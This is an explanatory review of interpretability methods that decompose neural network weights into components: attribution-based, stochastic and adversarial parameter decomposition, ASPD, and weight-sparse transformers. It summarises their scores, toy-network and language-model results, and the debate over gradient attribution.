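Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a candidate component. It can contain part of one weight and part of another, even in different layers. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), scores every component on every input. For a network with one output M,

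score of P = |P · ∇M|

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to all the weights. If the network has several outputs, APD computes the product for each one and takes the root mean square.

This is weight saliency applied to a direction in weight space. Subtracting P from the weights changes M by about −P · ∇M, just as deleting one weight changes it by about −w · ∂M/∂w. If P contains a single weight and zeros elsewhere, its score is that weight's absolute saliency. If P contains all of a neuron's outgoing weights and zeros elsewhere, its score is the absolute value of the neuron's attribution score with a zero baseline.

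The small network's six incoming weights can be split by input instead of by unit, so that one component holds the weights from x₁ and the other holds the weights from x₂. On the clean input (2, 1), where M is 9, the two components score as follows.

| Component | Weights into A, B and C | P · ∇M | True change in M if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 1, −1, 0 | 6 | −6 |
| From x₂ | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | −5 |

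The second prediction is wrong because, as before, it ignores B's ReLU.

Splitting by unit also gives components that add up to θ, so that requirement can't decide between the two. The input (0, 1) can. There the x₂ component alone reproduces the network's output of 3, whereas a split by unit needs all three components. APD prefers decompositions that need few components per input, and it searches for them in two steps:

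1. Run the network on an input and score every component.
2. Add up the k components with the highest scores, run the network with only those, and adjust them so that the output matches the original.

Two further penalties keep the sum of all components close to θ and keep each component simple, meaning its matrices have low rank and span few layers.

### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose correct decomposition they believed they knew. The first network compresses a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstructs the list. Only a few features are active at once, so each column of the weight matrix matters only when its feature is active, and the columns should be the components. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were 7% to 11% too short.

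In a harder test, 50 neurons approximated 100 functions, so each function had to use several neurons and share them with others. APD still found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components, the output barely changed if they kept the ones for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. However, some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers.

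The method was hard to use even at this size. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to choose k in advance, and small changes to the settings could spoil the result. Braun and colleagues suggested that the gradient score might contribute to this fragility, since it can miss a component whose effect passes through a saturated softmax.

### Learned importances and random masks

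*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient score with a learned one. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent computes how far the input points in one direction and adds that amount of a second direction to the output. Storing these two directions takes far less memory than storing a copy of the network.

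For each subcomponent, a very small neural network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) · r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may stay, shrink or disappear. Training requires the masked network to give the original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. A subcomponent's g can therefore stay high only if removing it would change the output.

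SPD varies its masks independently, so it can detect some backups that a gradient misses. In the earlier example M = q + b − qb, both gradients are zero when q and b are 1. If SPD gave q and b each an importance of 0, random masks would lower M from 1 to an average of 0.75, and training would correct this by raising at least one of the importances. Raising one would be enough, and which one would be arbitrary.

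Varying the masks also guards against a false decomposition that Braun and colleagues describe. It consists of networks that can each do one of the model's tasks, by any method, plus a last component equal to θ minus their sum. These components add up to θ, and one is enough for each task, but they may have nothing to do with how the model works. Partly removing the unused components in different combinations would expose this.

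The table compares the methods on the feature-squeezing networks. Direction is the cosine similarity between each true column and its best match, and length is the ratio of their sizes. Both are 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
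| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD also decomposed a three-layer version of the network with shared neurons, whereas APD had struggled beyond two layers. SPD's results on the multi-layer networks still varied with the random starting point.

### From toy networks to language models

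Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text by letting a subcomponent's importance depend on the other tokens. They applied it to GPT-2 small with 96 subcomponents, but on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. Like other successful edits, this is only weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

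*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) presented the first decomposition of a whole language model over general text. It split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD's random masks. The adversary uses gradient ascent to find the combination of permitted masks that does the most damage, and training makes the decomposition withstand it.

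The reconstruction is far from perfect. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The resistance to attack is also limited. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps.

The adversary changed the circuits substantially. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction both with and without adversarial masks.

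| How they chose the circuit | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with the rest removed by importance | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed mask | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two interpretable paths. One uses attention to carry forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Together, they are enough to produce "her" and give it a higher probability than the full model does, but they leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions.

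In a forum post, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, VPD's developers argue that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. That conclusion depends on how demanding a test should be. An adversary can combine partial removals into states that never occur when the model runs normally, and the VPD paper acknowledges that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. The six-part circuit is enough to predict "her" when everything else is off, but it doesn't include everything the prediction depends on.

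### Larger models and a local training signal

The developers also judged the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, in the post as narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give reason to doubt this in a later comparison, *Weights Read and Write Features*. They trained VPD and their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

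VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, which may be many layers after the matrix being decomposed. ASPD instead trains its components to reproduce that matrix's output. It also ties each component to a sparse feature of the activations, so the component switches on only when that feature is active.

Cao and colleagues tested the components in two ways. In the intruder test, they gave a language model four texts on which one component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. In the editing test, they used attribution patching to find the components that most affected a chosen feature, then deleted those components from the weights. They measured the selectivity of the edit as the change in that feature relative to the change in others, divided by the same ratio for randomly chosen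 components.

| Model | Intruder test, ASPD | Intruder test, VPD | Selectivity, ASPD | Selectivity, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 6.7 | 0.9 |

VPD's components were at about chance level in the two larger models. The test may put VPD at a disadvantage, since it is meant to decompose all of a model's matrices together. ASPD's advantage also comes with a weaker guarantee, because its loss does not require the components to add up to the original weights or to survive removal in any combination.

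Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, into 442,368 components, and found parts of the circuit for Mary and John. In one S-Inhibition Head, deleting a pair of components, one from the query weights and one from the key weights, largely removed the head's known attention pattern. Some components were broader than the known mechanism. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, rather than just to a token that follows "John".

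### Were the gradients to blame for APD's failures?

Researchers disagree about how much harm the gradient scores did. Some find that the scores nearly always match the effects of removing components one by one, especially scores that average the gradient along a path, and that they worked well enough on the toy tasks. Others object that a saturated softmax blocks the gradient in heads that have learned to attend reliably, so the scores miss some of the most dependable parts of the model.

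The objection is sound for attention, but it can't explain what went wrong with APD, because the toy networks on which SPD did better have no attention. They do have ReLUs, which can also flatten a gradient. Bushnaq and colleagues list the gradient scores as only one of four likely reasons for SPD's greater stability. The other three are that SPD removed the need to choose k, let every subcomponent learn from every input, and dropped the simplicity penalty, which they blame for APD's components being too short.

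Bushnaq and colleagues think a badly chosen k caused APD's error in the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. APD split the output weights into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single component that writes every neuron's result back. Even perfect scores would not have prevented APD's error, because APD keeps the k highest-scoring components, whatever their scores.

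The claim that gradients nearly always match removal is too strong. In the earlier comparison with exact patching, attribution patching did well on attention outputs in GPT-2 small but failed almost completely on MLP outputs in GPT-2 large.

The newer methods still use gradients. VPD draws the links in its circuits by multiplying a subcomponent's activation by a gradient and by its learned importance. In the editing test, attribution patching picked out useful components from ASPD's decomposition but did no better than chance with VPD's, so the same score can succeed or fail depending on the components it ranks. An exact test can also fail, as with the six-part circuit for "her". That test ran the masked model without a first-order estimate but still missed most of what mattered, because it tried only one combination of removals. Settling the matter would require running SPD with gradient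 scores in place of the learned importances and changing nothing else.

### Training a model that is already separated

A different approach is to train a model whose individual weights are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using models trained to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, which amounts to magnitude pruning throughout training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

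They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They learned an on-or-off mask for every node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel or a point at which a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switched-off nodes were fixed at their mean activations, so the circuits can still rely on those constants. They trained the masks to reduce the number of nodes left on while holding the task loss at a fixed target.

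At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher could check every connection by hand.

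Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to make mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

In these models each edge is a single nonzero weight, so weight saliency and zero-baseline edge scores summed over tokens are the same except for their sign. Gao and colleagues used neither score to choose their circuits, but a researcher who did would need to choose only a baseline and a way to combine scores across tokens, not whether to rank weights or edges.

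For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but a worse language model. A larger network improves both circuit size and language modeling, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them to match the capability of frontier models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations, but the results are preliminary.

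*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applied the idea to single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, a far larger share than in Pythia-70M, a dense model. The method could work on dense models if parameter decomposition finds pieces of their weights that are as easy to explain.
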